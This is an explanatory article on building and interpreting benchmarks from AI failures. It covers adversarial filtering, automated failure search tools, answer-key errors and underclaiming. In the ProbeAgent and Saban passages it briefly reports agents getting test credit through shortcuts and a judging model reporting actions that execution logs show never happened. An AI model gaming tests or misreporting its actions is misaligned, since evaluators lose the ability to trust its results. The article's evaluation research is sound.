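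The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The public set contains 2,500 questions. The collection was partly adversarial because contributors could watch the models answer and then revise a question. The organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer options if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

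At launch, the four main target models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the final set. The highest score in the paper was 13.4%, for o3-mini on the text-only questions. Models have since improved a lot, and GPT-5.6-Sol was right on about 79% of its attempts at the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues kept after removing flawed ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam as a legacy test, and the firm's index uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question set, instead.

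Models don't always reach correct answers on such a difficult exam through the intended reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions in which a model guessed, tried out numbers or worked backwards from a likely answer. The rate of these shortcuts was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Adversarial filtering increases the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions includes 30 with a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 970. Filtering would keep the 97 sound questions that the model missed and all 30 faulty ones, assuming the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. Faulty questions would rise from 3% of the pool to 24% of the test. If the model correctly answered 99% of the sound questions, only about 10 sound questions would remain, and three quarters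 of the test would be faulty.

Filtering therefore needs better answer keys as the target models improve. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved a similar result for repeated rounds of adversarial collection. If some labels are wrong, the benchmark increasingly concentrates on the mislabelled items and stops representing the task.

Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to this problem because its questions are hard to check. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Before the release, the organisers had outside experts audit two samples of 200 questions. After the second audit, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers, or about 385 questions. After the release, they paid for reports of errors and removed major ones.

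Some of the disputed answers are correct. In several cases, one reviewer knew of confirming evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. The result also depends on the rule for counting disagreement. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

### Collecting failures from real use

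Someone posted the car-wash question online, and researchers then built whole test sets around it. Before CORE-100, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a broader set of 142 questions with five kinds of hidden requirement. The models did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car-wash question. They got 61.5% of those questions right, compared with between 82% and 93% for each of the other four kinds.

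Kelly and colleagues used this source more systematically for Humanity's First Exam. They collected widely shared posts on X and Reddit showing new models making elementary mistakes. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams until they had 500 prompts, which they grouped under 23 basic abilities. Then they wrote new questions for each ability, because the published ones might have been in models' training data.

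Failures from real use can cover odd combinations of circumstances that no researcher would think to write about. They also keep the user's own wording and omissions. Invented items are often tidier and may test something that hardly anyone needs. For example, one of Kelly and colleagues' new questions asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Public posts are still a skewed sample of real failures. People share mistakes that are funny and obvious at a glance, and Kelly and colleagues reinforced this bias by requiring that a failure on each question have "shock value". A wrong figure on page 30 of a report is unlikely to spread, partly because the user may never notice it. Some people who post failures were also trying to trick the model. A developer's logs would reflect ordinary use much better, but they contain customers' private data and outsiders can rarely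 see them.

### Checks for a sound test set

Six checks catch most of the faults described above. The table shows how three recent sets did on them.

| Check | CORE-100 | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answer key | At least 4 of 5 raters agreed on each item | Expert review, with 15.4% disagreement in the final audit | Audit for wrong answers and ambiguity |
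| Human baseline | Yes, from the raters who selected the items | None | 90.8% on the original questions, from four people |
| Matched items that a model should pass | A second version of every item | None | Three variants of each question, but no easier controls |
| Several target models | No model took part in selection | Four, or six for text-only questions | Five |
| Hidden portion | None | A private set | About 80% of the questions |
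| Record of candidates | 141 tried, 100 kept | Over 70,000 attempts, 2,500 questions kept | 321 original questions passed screening, 136 kept |

An answer key is independent if other people reach the same answers as its writer without seeing them first. Grading needs the same care. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark some of the CORE-100 answers, and in one trial they told it which hidden requirement each scenario was about. In scenarios where the requirement didn't apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the hint, its marks matched the true results on all 480 answers.

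A human baseline helps distinguish questions that are hard for models from questions that are flawed. Tang found three BrainBench questions that none of eight models got right, and interpreted them as shared blind spots. But Tang had no formal human baseline, and a question with a wrong or debatable answer key would produce the same result. Ideally, the people who provide the baseline should not also select the items. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores are too high for this reason, because they dropped any scenario on which the raters disagreed much.

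*SenseMath* (2026) shows the need for matched items most clearly. It tests whether models can recognise when a calculation has a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time, so it scored 100% on the problems that had a shortcut and 0% on the matched problems that didn't.

Using several target models, preferably from different developers, makes a test set less likely to reflect one model's peculiarities. Kelly and colleagues used five, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A builder can also select items without using models, as Li and colleagues did, and accept that some will be too easy. The choice of target models strongly affects how to interpret the scores, because those models start at a disadvantage.

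Keeping some test questions hidden guards against training on the test. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar hidden ones, its developer probably trained it on the public ones, deliberately or not. CORE-100 has no hidden questions, so its scores will become harder to trust as new models come out.

Finally, a record of the candidates shows how hard the builder had to search for failures. A test set of 40 failures looks the same whether the builder tried 50 candidates or 50,000, but the first case suggests a common weakness and the second a rare one. The record should count distinct questions. The 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam probably include many revisions of the same question, so they don't show what share of experts' questions the models got wrong.

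Li and colleagues kept the most complete record of the three. They published all 141 candidates with the reasons for any exclusions, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the chosen items before running any model on them, so anyone can check that the items didn't change afterwards. They also disclosed that they had lowered the minimum average rating for how natural each scenario sounded from the planned 4 out of 5 to 3, because the original minimum would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

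## Automated searches for failures

Programs can now produce test questions for a few cents each, compared with about $1.00 for a human-written item in Adversarial NLI, so they can try thousands of questions where a team of writers would try dozens. A program that searches for failures has to generate inputs the model is likely to fail on, confirm that the model's answers are wrong, and group the errors into kinds that someone can describe.

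Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered "Montreal". They wondered whether it tends to place colder cities further north, so they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. It answered "South", which is also wrong. In this example, they generated a possible failure by thinking of the second question, confirmed it by looking up the latitudes, and described the group as "places colder cities further north". That description may be wrong, since a model that is bad at latitudes in general could make the same two mistakes.

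### How ProbeLLM searches

In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a program that does all three tasks. It starts with questions that the target model got wrong on five existing benchmarks, which range from academic knowledge to basic Python programming. It then generates 100 new questions for each benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions in the main experiments.

The program writes new questions in two ways. In "Macro" mode, it groups the existing questions by topic, shows GPT-5.2 a typical question from each group, and prompts it to write questions on other topics. In "Micro" mode, it takes one existing question and changes details such as the names, to test whether the target model fails again on a similar question.

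To divide its effort, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine. Each question is a point in a tree, and the questions derived from it are its branches. For each branch, the program records how many times it has generated a new question there (N) and how many of those questions the target model failed (E). It then chooses the branch with the highest value of

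E/N + β × √(log N₀ / N)

where N₀ is the count for the point from which the branches grow. The first part is high for branches that have produced many failures, and the second is high for branches that the program has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance.

Suppose the program has generated 30 Micro questions with 15 failures and 10 Macro questions with 3 failures. If β is 1, Micro scores 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 and Macro scores 0.30 + 0.61 = 0.91, so the next question is a Macro one, even though Macro has the lower failure rate. If β is 0.5, Micro has the higher score, 0.68 to 0.60. ProbeLLM uses this rule first to choose between the modes, and then to choose a question within the mode.

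The program accepts only questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 works out a reference answer using web searches and Python code, then checks whether the target model's answer matches it.

To group the failures, GPT-5.2 first describes what went wrong in each one. An embedding model turns the question and this description into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves out failures that don't fit in any of them. A language model describes each large group. It is shown a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right, to help it describe the limits of the failure.

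### What ProbeLLM found

A question cost between about 5 and 10 cents on average, depending on the benchmark and the mode. Testing one model with 500 questions therefore cost less than $50. For four models, Huang, Jiang and colleagues compared the resulting groups with those from the models' failures on the original benchmarks:

| Target model | Groups from fixed benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) |
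|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

ProbeLLM's groups are much smaller, so part of the difference may come from dividing failures more finely. The researchers also grouped an equal mix of failures from both sources. Few groups contained failures from both, which is better evidence that ProbeLLM found something new. But the grouping also depends on the text of the question. If GPT-5.2 writes in a different style from the benchmarks' authors, its questions could end up in separate groups even when the errors are the same.

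Newer OpenAI models had fewer groups of failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 75% of the generated questions, in 16 groups, while GPT-5.2 failed 29%, in 5 groups. The trend did not hold for four small Mistral models. The oldest failed 81% of the questions and the newest 57%, but both had 16 groups. One of GPT-5.2's groups was about hyperfine splitting, a detail in the spectra that chemists use to study molecules with unpaired electrons. A general benchmark would probably have at most one question on this, which is too few to show a pattern.

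Many failures don't form a pattern. In the five models for which the researchers give a figure, 32% to 50% of failures fitted no group.

### Grouping questions by which models fail them

Questions on different subjects may be hard for the same models, so *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions mainly by which models get them wrong. Saban is at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

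Saban gathered the results of 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. Saban combined each question's 18 pass-or-fail results with an embedding of its text, giving the text a tenth of the weight, and a clustering algorithm found 25 groups. GPT-5.4 then read five questions from each group and gave the group a name.

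These groups are meant to reveal a new model's weak areas with few questions. To test this, Saban left out one model, formed the groups from the other 17, and chose 50 questions spread across the groups. Saban ranked the groups from weakest to strongest by the left-out model's results on those 50 questions, then compared this ranking with the one from all the questions. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

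Tau averaged 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions and 0.64 for 50 questions spread across the benchmarks. Without ties, a tau of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs of groups are in the right order, and a tau of 0.34 means that about 67% are.

The result at 50 questions looks partly lucky. With 25 questions, the method scored 0.33 and random choice scored 0.31. With 100, it scored 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for spreading questions across benchmarks. More questions should not make the ranking worse. The method also doesn't help rank the models themselves. With 25 questions, its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.60 with the full ranking, compared with 0.72 for random choice.

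The scoring is a bigger concern. All four leading models apparently failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU and 453 of the 500 from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, though models of this generation normally get most of these right. In a group of questions on business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96%, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed only 7%. Saban ran GPT-5.4 directly but took Llama's results from an archived leaderboard, so a grading fault is more likely than a real weakness. More than half of the entries in the table of passes and failures were also missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. Some groups may therefore reflect how Saban compiled the data more than what the models can do.

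### Asking a person about a few errors

A program can also search with a little human help. In active slice discovery, it trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples to recognise members of a slice. A person then labels the cases where the classifier's predictions are least certain, and the program retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats the process.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a collection of online comments, representing each comment with internal data from Llama 3.1 8B. Slices based on readers' reactions were the hardest. For comments that drew a "disagree" reaction, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels, but it needed careful tuning, which could easily require more labels in practice. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning Christians, were easier,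 probably because their comments share obvious words.

The experiment suggests that someone who has noticed a few cold-city errors could easily find the rest in a large set of mistakes. It didn't test whether the method can find a failure mode nobody has thought of, because people had already defined all these slices and labelled the comments.

### Searching through image prompts

Image generators allow a more exhaustive search because a program can assemble prompts from a list of parts. *FAILURE ATLAS* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) combined 758 things, such as "tomato", with 437 attributes, such as "pink". The program tried each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generated 25 images for each prompt, and another AI model, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered multiple-choice questions about what the images showed. A prompt counted as an error slice if its success rate was below 80%.

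The program skipped longer versions of a prompt that had already failed. If a model can't draw a dog, there is little point in asking for a jumping dog. The program also learned to predict which prompts would fail and tried those first, which roughly doubled the speed of the search.

The search found 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, after about 11 million images, and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo is the better of the two models, but it had more error slices because it failed fewer of the simple prompts, so the program went on to test more than twice as many prompts in total. SDXL Turbo failed 42% of its prompts, against 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some failures are specific. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, although it could draw a purple one.

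### Mistakes in the checking

Five annotators examined a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. The wrong reference answers matter more as models improve, as in adversarial filtering. If GPT-5.2 fails 29% of the questions, and the judge marks it wrong on every question with a bad reference answer, about a fifth of its apparent failures are false. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fails 75%, the share would be less than a tenth. The annotators always agreed with the judge on whether an answer was correct, but a reliable judge can't correct for a wrong reference answer.

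Missed failures are harder to notice than false ones. If the model that writes the reference answer has the same false belief as the target model, the judge will accept the wrong answer and the search will miss the failure. Web searches and Python reduce this risk, which is greatest when a model tests itself. Using a different model to write the questions helps only if that model is good enough. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is a much weaker question writer, so many of the extra failures may come from its mistakes.

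A judge's mistakes can also create false failures. In Chen and colleagues' check, Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with people on 96% of things but only 84% of attributes. Suppose a generator draws an attribute correctly in all 25 images, and the judge wrongly rejects each image with a probability of 16%. The measured success rate would then fall below 80% about a fifth of the time, and the program would record a false error slice. Not all of the judge's disagreements with people are wrong rejections, so the real share is probably lower, but even a small share would produce many false slices in such a large search.

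Agents are harder still to check because each test needs a working environment and a program that checks the result. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended ProbeLLM's approach to agents. It first required that a reference solution pass each test and that doing nothing fail, which ruled out 349 of 1,451 attempts to build a test. A reviewing model then rejected another 638, most often because an agent could get credit through a shortcut. The same model built and reviewed the tests, so it may have missed faults it was prone to make.

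Wherever they can, evaluators should check what an agent actually did. In a separate experiment, Saban found that a judging model often reported that agents had carried out an action when the execution logs showed they hadn't.

### Labels that don't predict

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 unsupported statements by AI meeting assistants into eight kinds. Made-up or over-specific action items account for 15.8% of the findings for GPT-5.2-chat and 8.3% of those for GPT-4.1. Such a comparison is useful only if different people would assign the same labels to the same statements.

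*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much automated failure labelling can depend on the order in which labels are checked. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled twelve models' wrong answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. One label covered cases where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Half of the wrong answers fitted more than one label, and the program assigned the first matching label it checked. Changing the order of the checks moved the share of failures labelled as dropped or misused details from 26% to 76%.

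Beesetty also compared Claude's labels with those of native speakers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.93 for whether an answer was wrong, but only 0.09 for whether the label applied. Two groups of native speakers agreed with each other fairly well (0.66), so the label was usable. When Claude received the same instructions as the speakers, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64, which means the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement.

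Some apparent failures came from errors in the questions. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems omitted a necessary condition, so models that solved the problem as written got a different answer from the answer key. Claude often labelled these answers as reasoning failures.

FailureScope's labels have a similar weakness. A second model checked an earlier version with 15 groups and rated only 55% of the sampled questions as matching their group's label. The figure was 93% for arithmetic but 30% for the most mixed groups.

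A label that everyone applies consistently may still only summarise past errors without predicting new ones. ProbeLLM's annotators rated its descriptions above 4 out of 5 for faithfulness and usefulness, but they were judging failures the program had already found. Saban had GPT-5.4 write 1,203 new tasks aimed at FailureScope's groups, which shows that the labels are clear enough to write tasks from, but not that models fail these tasks more often than other tasks.

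### Many versions of one failure

A search that returns to known weaknesses will find many near copies of the same failure. ProbeLLM's Micro mode deliberately returns to them, and it accounted for 64% to 77% of the questions in the main test of GPT-5.2. Near copies form a dense group, so a large group may only mean that the program kept rewriting one question.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer a proof that Micro mode will identify a failure mode if it tries enough variants. If each variant fails with probability at least p, the chance of at least one more failure in n tries is at least

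1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula is correct, but requiring only one more failure is a very weak test. A model that got 10% of all questions wrong at random would fail at least one of 20 variants 88% of the time, so it would appear to have a failure mode in most places the program searched.

Counts of failure modes also depend on how finely a program divides the errors. In one test with 961 failures, ProbeAgent's full method produced 505 groups. Without the rule that members of a group must be similar overall, it produced 23, one of which contained 650 failures. In the main results, 361 of the 565 groups contained only one failure, so most groups were not yet failure modes.

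A single weakness can also be reported as several different failures. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested which features of a question were associated with errors when Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up codes in linked tables. Six patterns passed their checks, but five were versions of the same problem with long chains of lookups. Similarly, an image generator that can't make things pink would fail on pink tomatoes, pink clocks and pink bridges, and FailureAtlas would count each as a separate error slice.

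### Testing a proposed failure mode

A real failure mode should predict errors on questions that nobody has written yet. Huang, Ma and colleagues came close to testing this. For each failure, they wrote new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the setting, for example from a spreadsheet analysis to a database query, and ran the same agent on them.

Of the 119 explanations tested this way, 94 had at least three new tasks. Each had seemed to fit the original error, but 48 of the 94 failed completely, because the error never recurred in the new tasks. The error recurred in fewer than two thirds of the new tasks for another 26, and in at least two thirds for the remaining 20.

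Some of the 20 successes may not depend on their supposed triggers, because there were no comparison tasks without the trigger. The search normally ran each task three times and counted the error if it appeared in any run. If an agent made some error in 30% of its runs, whatever the task, it would make the error at least once in three runs 66% of the time. It would do so on at least two of three tasks 73% of the time, so the explanation would usually pass even if its trigger had nothing to do with the error.

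A better test writes fresh items from the description alone and compares them with matched controls. For the cold-city errors, it would work like this:

1. Fix the description in advance, including the trigger and the expected mistake: "When the colder of two cities is further south, the model places it further north."
2. Give only this description to a writer who hasn't seen the original failures, and ask for 100 new questions.
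3. For each question, write a control that differs only in the trigger. Here, that means two equally famous cities with the same difference in latitude, where the colder one is further north.
4. Have someone else check all 200 answers before the model sees the questions.
5. Run the model on both sets with the same settings and grading, and compare the error rates.

If the model got 30 of the new questions wrong and 8 of the controls, the difference would be 22 percentage points. Its standard error is

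√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.053

so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 32 points. That would be good evidence for the description. If the error rates were 30% and 28%, the model would probably be bad at latitudes in general, and the part about cold would be wrong. If both were near zero, the original errors were probably flukes, or they depended on something that the description left out.

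An evaluator needs more questions to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 10%, the evaluator needs about 200 questions in each set. At ProbeLLM's prices, these questions would cost less than $40, and someone would also need time to check the answers.

A search that proposes many failure modes will also produce some that appear real only by chance. Repantis and colleagues shuffle the labels that mark which questions have a feature to see how large a difference chance can produce. They then use questions they had set aside to recheck any pattern that stands out. In their table-lookup task, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions with long chains wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others, and the difference easily passed both checks.

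SliceLine, an existing tool, found groups with high error rates in samples from two public benchmarks, but none of the features that Repantis and colleagues tested passed their checks. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of that size, error rates had to differ by at least 36 percentage points for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern. An evaluator limited to an existing benchmark often can't reliably confirm much smaller differences, but one who writes new questions can keep adding them until the test is large enough.

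## What a low score on a failure-selected test shows

A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and publishes the highest score has selected on the outcome. So has someone who tries 1,000 questions on a model and keeps the ones it gets wrong, except that this selection lowers the score. The resulting test set can still show that a kind of error exists, but the model's score on it depends on how the builder chose the questions.

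Rerunning the test can reveal part of this effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question in a pool correctly each time it is asked. If an evaluator asks each question once and keeps only the failures, the model's score on that set is 0%, but it would score about 80% on a second try. Real models fail some questions consistently, so their scores usually rise much less. This chance variation between tries probably accounts for some of the few points that the target models scored on Humanity's Last Exam.

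### Zero by construction

The size of a model's score on a failure-selected test means little, even when the model fails the same questions every time. Bowman (2022) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test set on which it will score zero. This can be done to a model that is wrong half the time or to one that is wrong once in a million questions, so the zero doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Models that closely resemble the one whose mistakes were collected will also do badly, because they make many of the same mistakes.

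In many language tasks, careful human annotators disagree about some items, and the answer key records the majority view. If a test included only the items on which one of these annotators was in the minority, that person would score zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on failure-selected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) shows how much of a low score can come from selection. The researchers asked crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to write questions normally and others to try to fool BERT, a Google language model, for a bonus of 15 cents per success. The table shows how often BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the expected answer.

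| Questions | BERT (the target) | RoBERTa (not a target) |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Trying to fool BERT made the questions only slightly harder. Nearly all of the drop in scores came from discarding the questions that failed to fool it. RoBERTa lost more than three quarters of its score even though it wasn't used in the selection. The two models were equally good on the normal questions, and both got about 73% on questions like the ones they had trained on. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that RoBERTa was clearly better and that both were nearly useless at reading.

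Readers of Humanity's Last Exam could easily make a similar mistake. Phan and colleagues write that the low accuracy of leading models highlights "a significant gap" between them and human experts. But the organisers had rejected questions that the models answered correctly, so those models would have scored low whether the gap was large or small. No group of experts took the exam for comparison. There may well have been a large gap in early 2025, but showing it would take other evidence. The low scores establish the weaker claim that experts could write thousands of questions these models would miss.

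### Wrong answer keys among the failures

Selecting failures also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, which lowers the scores of later models. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time on 1,000 items, 20 of which have a wrong key, it misses 49 of the 980 sound items. It also answers 19 of the 20 faulty items correctly, but those answers are marked wrong. Assuming its one mistake on the faulty items matches the key, 68 items count as failures, and 19 of them (28%) have a wrong key. A later model that made no mistakes would score only 72% on these 68 items, and readers would probably take the missing 28 points for a weakness in the model.

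Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a general formula for the share of selected items with a wrong key:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrongly keyed items in the original pool, c is the share of those items selected for the test set, and f is the share of all items selected. In the example, θ = 0.02 × 0.95/0.068 ≈ 0.28. If a builder makes the selection stricter, f usually falls faster than c, so θ rises.

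Guo measured this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of whether a model can name the object in a picture. People have relabelled these photographs twice, and according to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the quarter of the photographs that one older model misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is the kind of failure a builder would hope to find.

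Questions that every model misses are also suspect in other kinds of test. *DatBench* (2026) used an AI judge to review such questions in existing image benchmarks. The judge rejected 36 of 57 questions from ChartQA, which is about reading charts, and 131 of 342 from AI2D, which is about diagrams. Most of the rejected questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, though the judge may have made mistakes too. For Humanity's Last Exam, The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an outside audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, whose figure is well above the organisers' own estimates.

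Careful checking after the selection seems to prevent much of this. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older model misclassified, but its builders then had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. Guo had one annotator check 200 of its images. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The other 60 were unclear, so the true figure could be much higher. AdVQA contains image questions that had fooled models, and its builders threw out those that annotators judged invalid. For 10.5% of the remaining questions, fewer than half of ten annotators gave the official answer, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set of the same type.

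Removing doubtful items can change a score a lot without making the test easy. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and ran 36 other models on them, which averaged 22% accuracy. On the 444 photographs that both relabellings agreed showed only the labelled object, the same 36 models averaged 44%, so they were still wrong more than half the time. Some of the rise may come from leaving out crowded scenes rather than from fixing labels. Guo recommends that benchmark builders publish the error rate of the selected items next to the accuracy table.

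### Skills that drop out of the test

A test built from a target model's failures leaves out everything the target could already do, even if the answer key is perfect. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this can remove whole skills that the task requires. For example, if the target always handles doses correctly when the patient's weight is in kilograms, the test will have no such questions, so it won't show whether a new model is bad at them.

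A low score on a failure-selected test can be badly misleading. In the 1,000-item example, removing the 20 items with wrong keys leaves 49 real failures and 931 items that the target got right. Suppose two new models, C and D, each answer 29 of the 49 correctly.

| | Items the target failed (49) | Items the target passed (931) | All sound items (980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0% | 100% | 95% |
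| Model C | 59% | 98% | 96% |
| Model D | 59% | 90% | 88% |

C and D tie on the failure-selected set and the target comes last, but over the whole pool, C is slightly better than the target and D is much worse. Bowman and Dahl point out that such a benchmark rewards developers for making models that are different from the target without being better. A developer could raise its model's score by avoiding the target's training data, so that the model makes different mistakes, most of which the test wouldn't include.

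They propose keeping conventional benchmarks as the main measure and holding occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems. The contests would measure how hard each system is to fool, which is more informative because every system faces the same attempts.

### Comparing models on such a set

Biased scores might still rank models correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with AFLite, which filters out predictable items. They applied it to four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the target, then ran all 18 on each filtered set.

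The ranking of the models changed with the choice of target. Models dropped several places when they served as their own target, except for the weakest ones, which were already near the bottom. Strong targets also pushed scores close together, so that a few questions can change the ranking. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% when the strongest model was the target, and guessing would have given about 33%.

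Filtering also favoured items on which people disagree. For two of the datasets, Phang and colleagues had separate judgements from five annotators on each item. The stronger the target, the less the annotators agreed about the items that remained. The researchers couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but the ranking of the models depended on them either way.

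Some comparisons between models still hold. Stronger models still tended to score higher than weaker ones on the two multiple-choice datasets, as they did on sets people had written to fool a model, although the targeted model again did unusually badly. Faulty labels may also distort rankings less than scores. Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, another set of misclassified photographs, with corrected labels, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

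A failure-selected set can therefore probably separate models that differ a lot, as long as none of them is the target or a close relative. It is less reliable for measuring how much models have improved. Models have made real progress on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, but the early scores were low partly because the organisers chose questions that the early models missed. Those scores understated what the early models could do, so measuring from them exaggerates the improvement.

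In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way to build benchmarks. Bowman still considers it promising for analysing how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known group of models. For benchmarks, Bowman would use the failures to decide which skills to test, then hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions on those skills.

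### Underclaiming

Misreading a failure-selected test can lead to underclaiming, which means stating that systems are less capable than the evidence shows. Bowman found a paper that cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. Bowman writes that it is easy to find such citations with no mention that people wrote the test items to fool a model.

Another way is to cite old failures against new systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one, about half the earlier system's error on the altered test. In 2020, a prize-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

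Analysis papers often lag behind the systems they discuss. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 language conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. That matters because BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, on which a newer model with almost the same interface scored 96%. The researchers could probably have run their analyses on the newer model with little extra work. (A later sample from another conference had a median lag of two years.)

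Bowman worries most about credibility. If a company can see that a system works well for its purposes, it has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing. It may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to persuade governments to prepare for more capable systems.

Overclaiming is probably a bigger problem than underclaiming. Bowman accepts that hype is real and likely at its worst in company publicity and the media, which reach far more people than conference papers. But exaggerating a model's weaknesses doesn't correct the hype. If a developer tells a hospital that a model is brilliant and a researcher says it is useless, the hospital still doesn't know which cases the model can handle.

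Another reply accepts that researchers underclaim but disputes the reason. Bowman presents underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. Researchers also have more ordinary motives, which exist even in fields without hype. A new method looks better if the existing ones look bad, and the researchers who compared their fluid simulations with weak standard methods had the same incentive. A paper also seems more important if it solves a serious problem. Other researchers may copy an old description of a result without checking whether it still holds.

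These motives explain some of Bowman's own examples better than a wish to counter hype does. One paper cited an argument that no system can learn meaning from text alone to promote a new training technique that still relied on text alone. There is little sign that it was meant to counter hype. If this is the usual cause, appeals for balance won't help much, and reviewers should treat claims about the failures of earlier systems as strictly as claims about the success of the new one.

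### The same dispute in 2026

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The paper also estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

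The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a test date. For the rest, they usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index. Those papers may be more careful than average, so the true gap could easily lie between the two figures.

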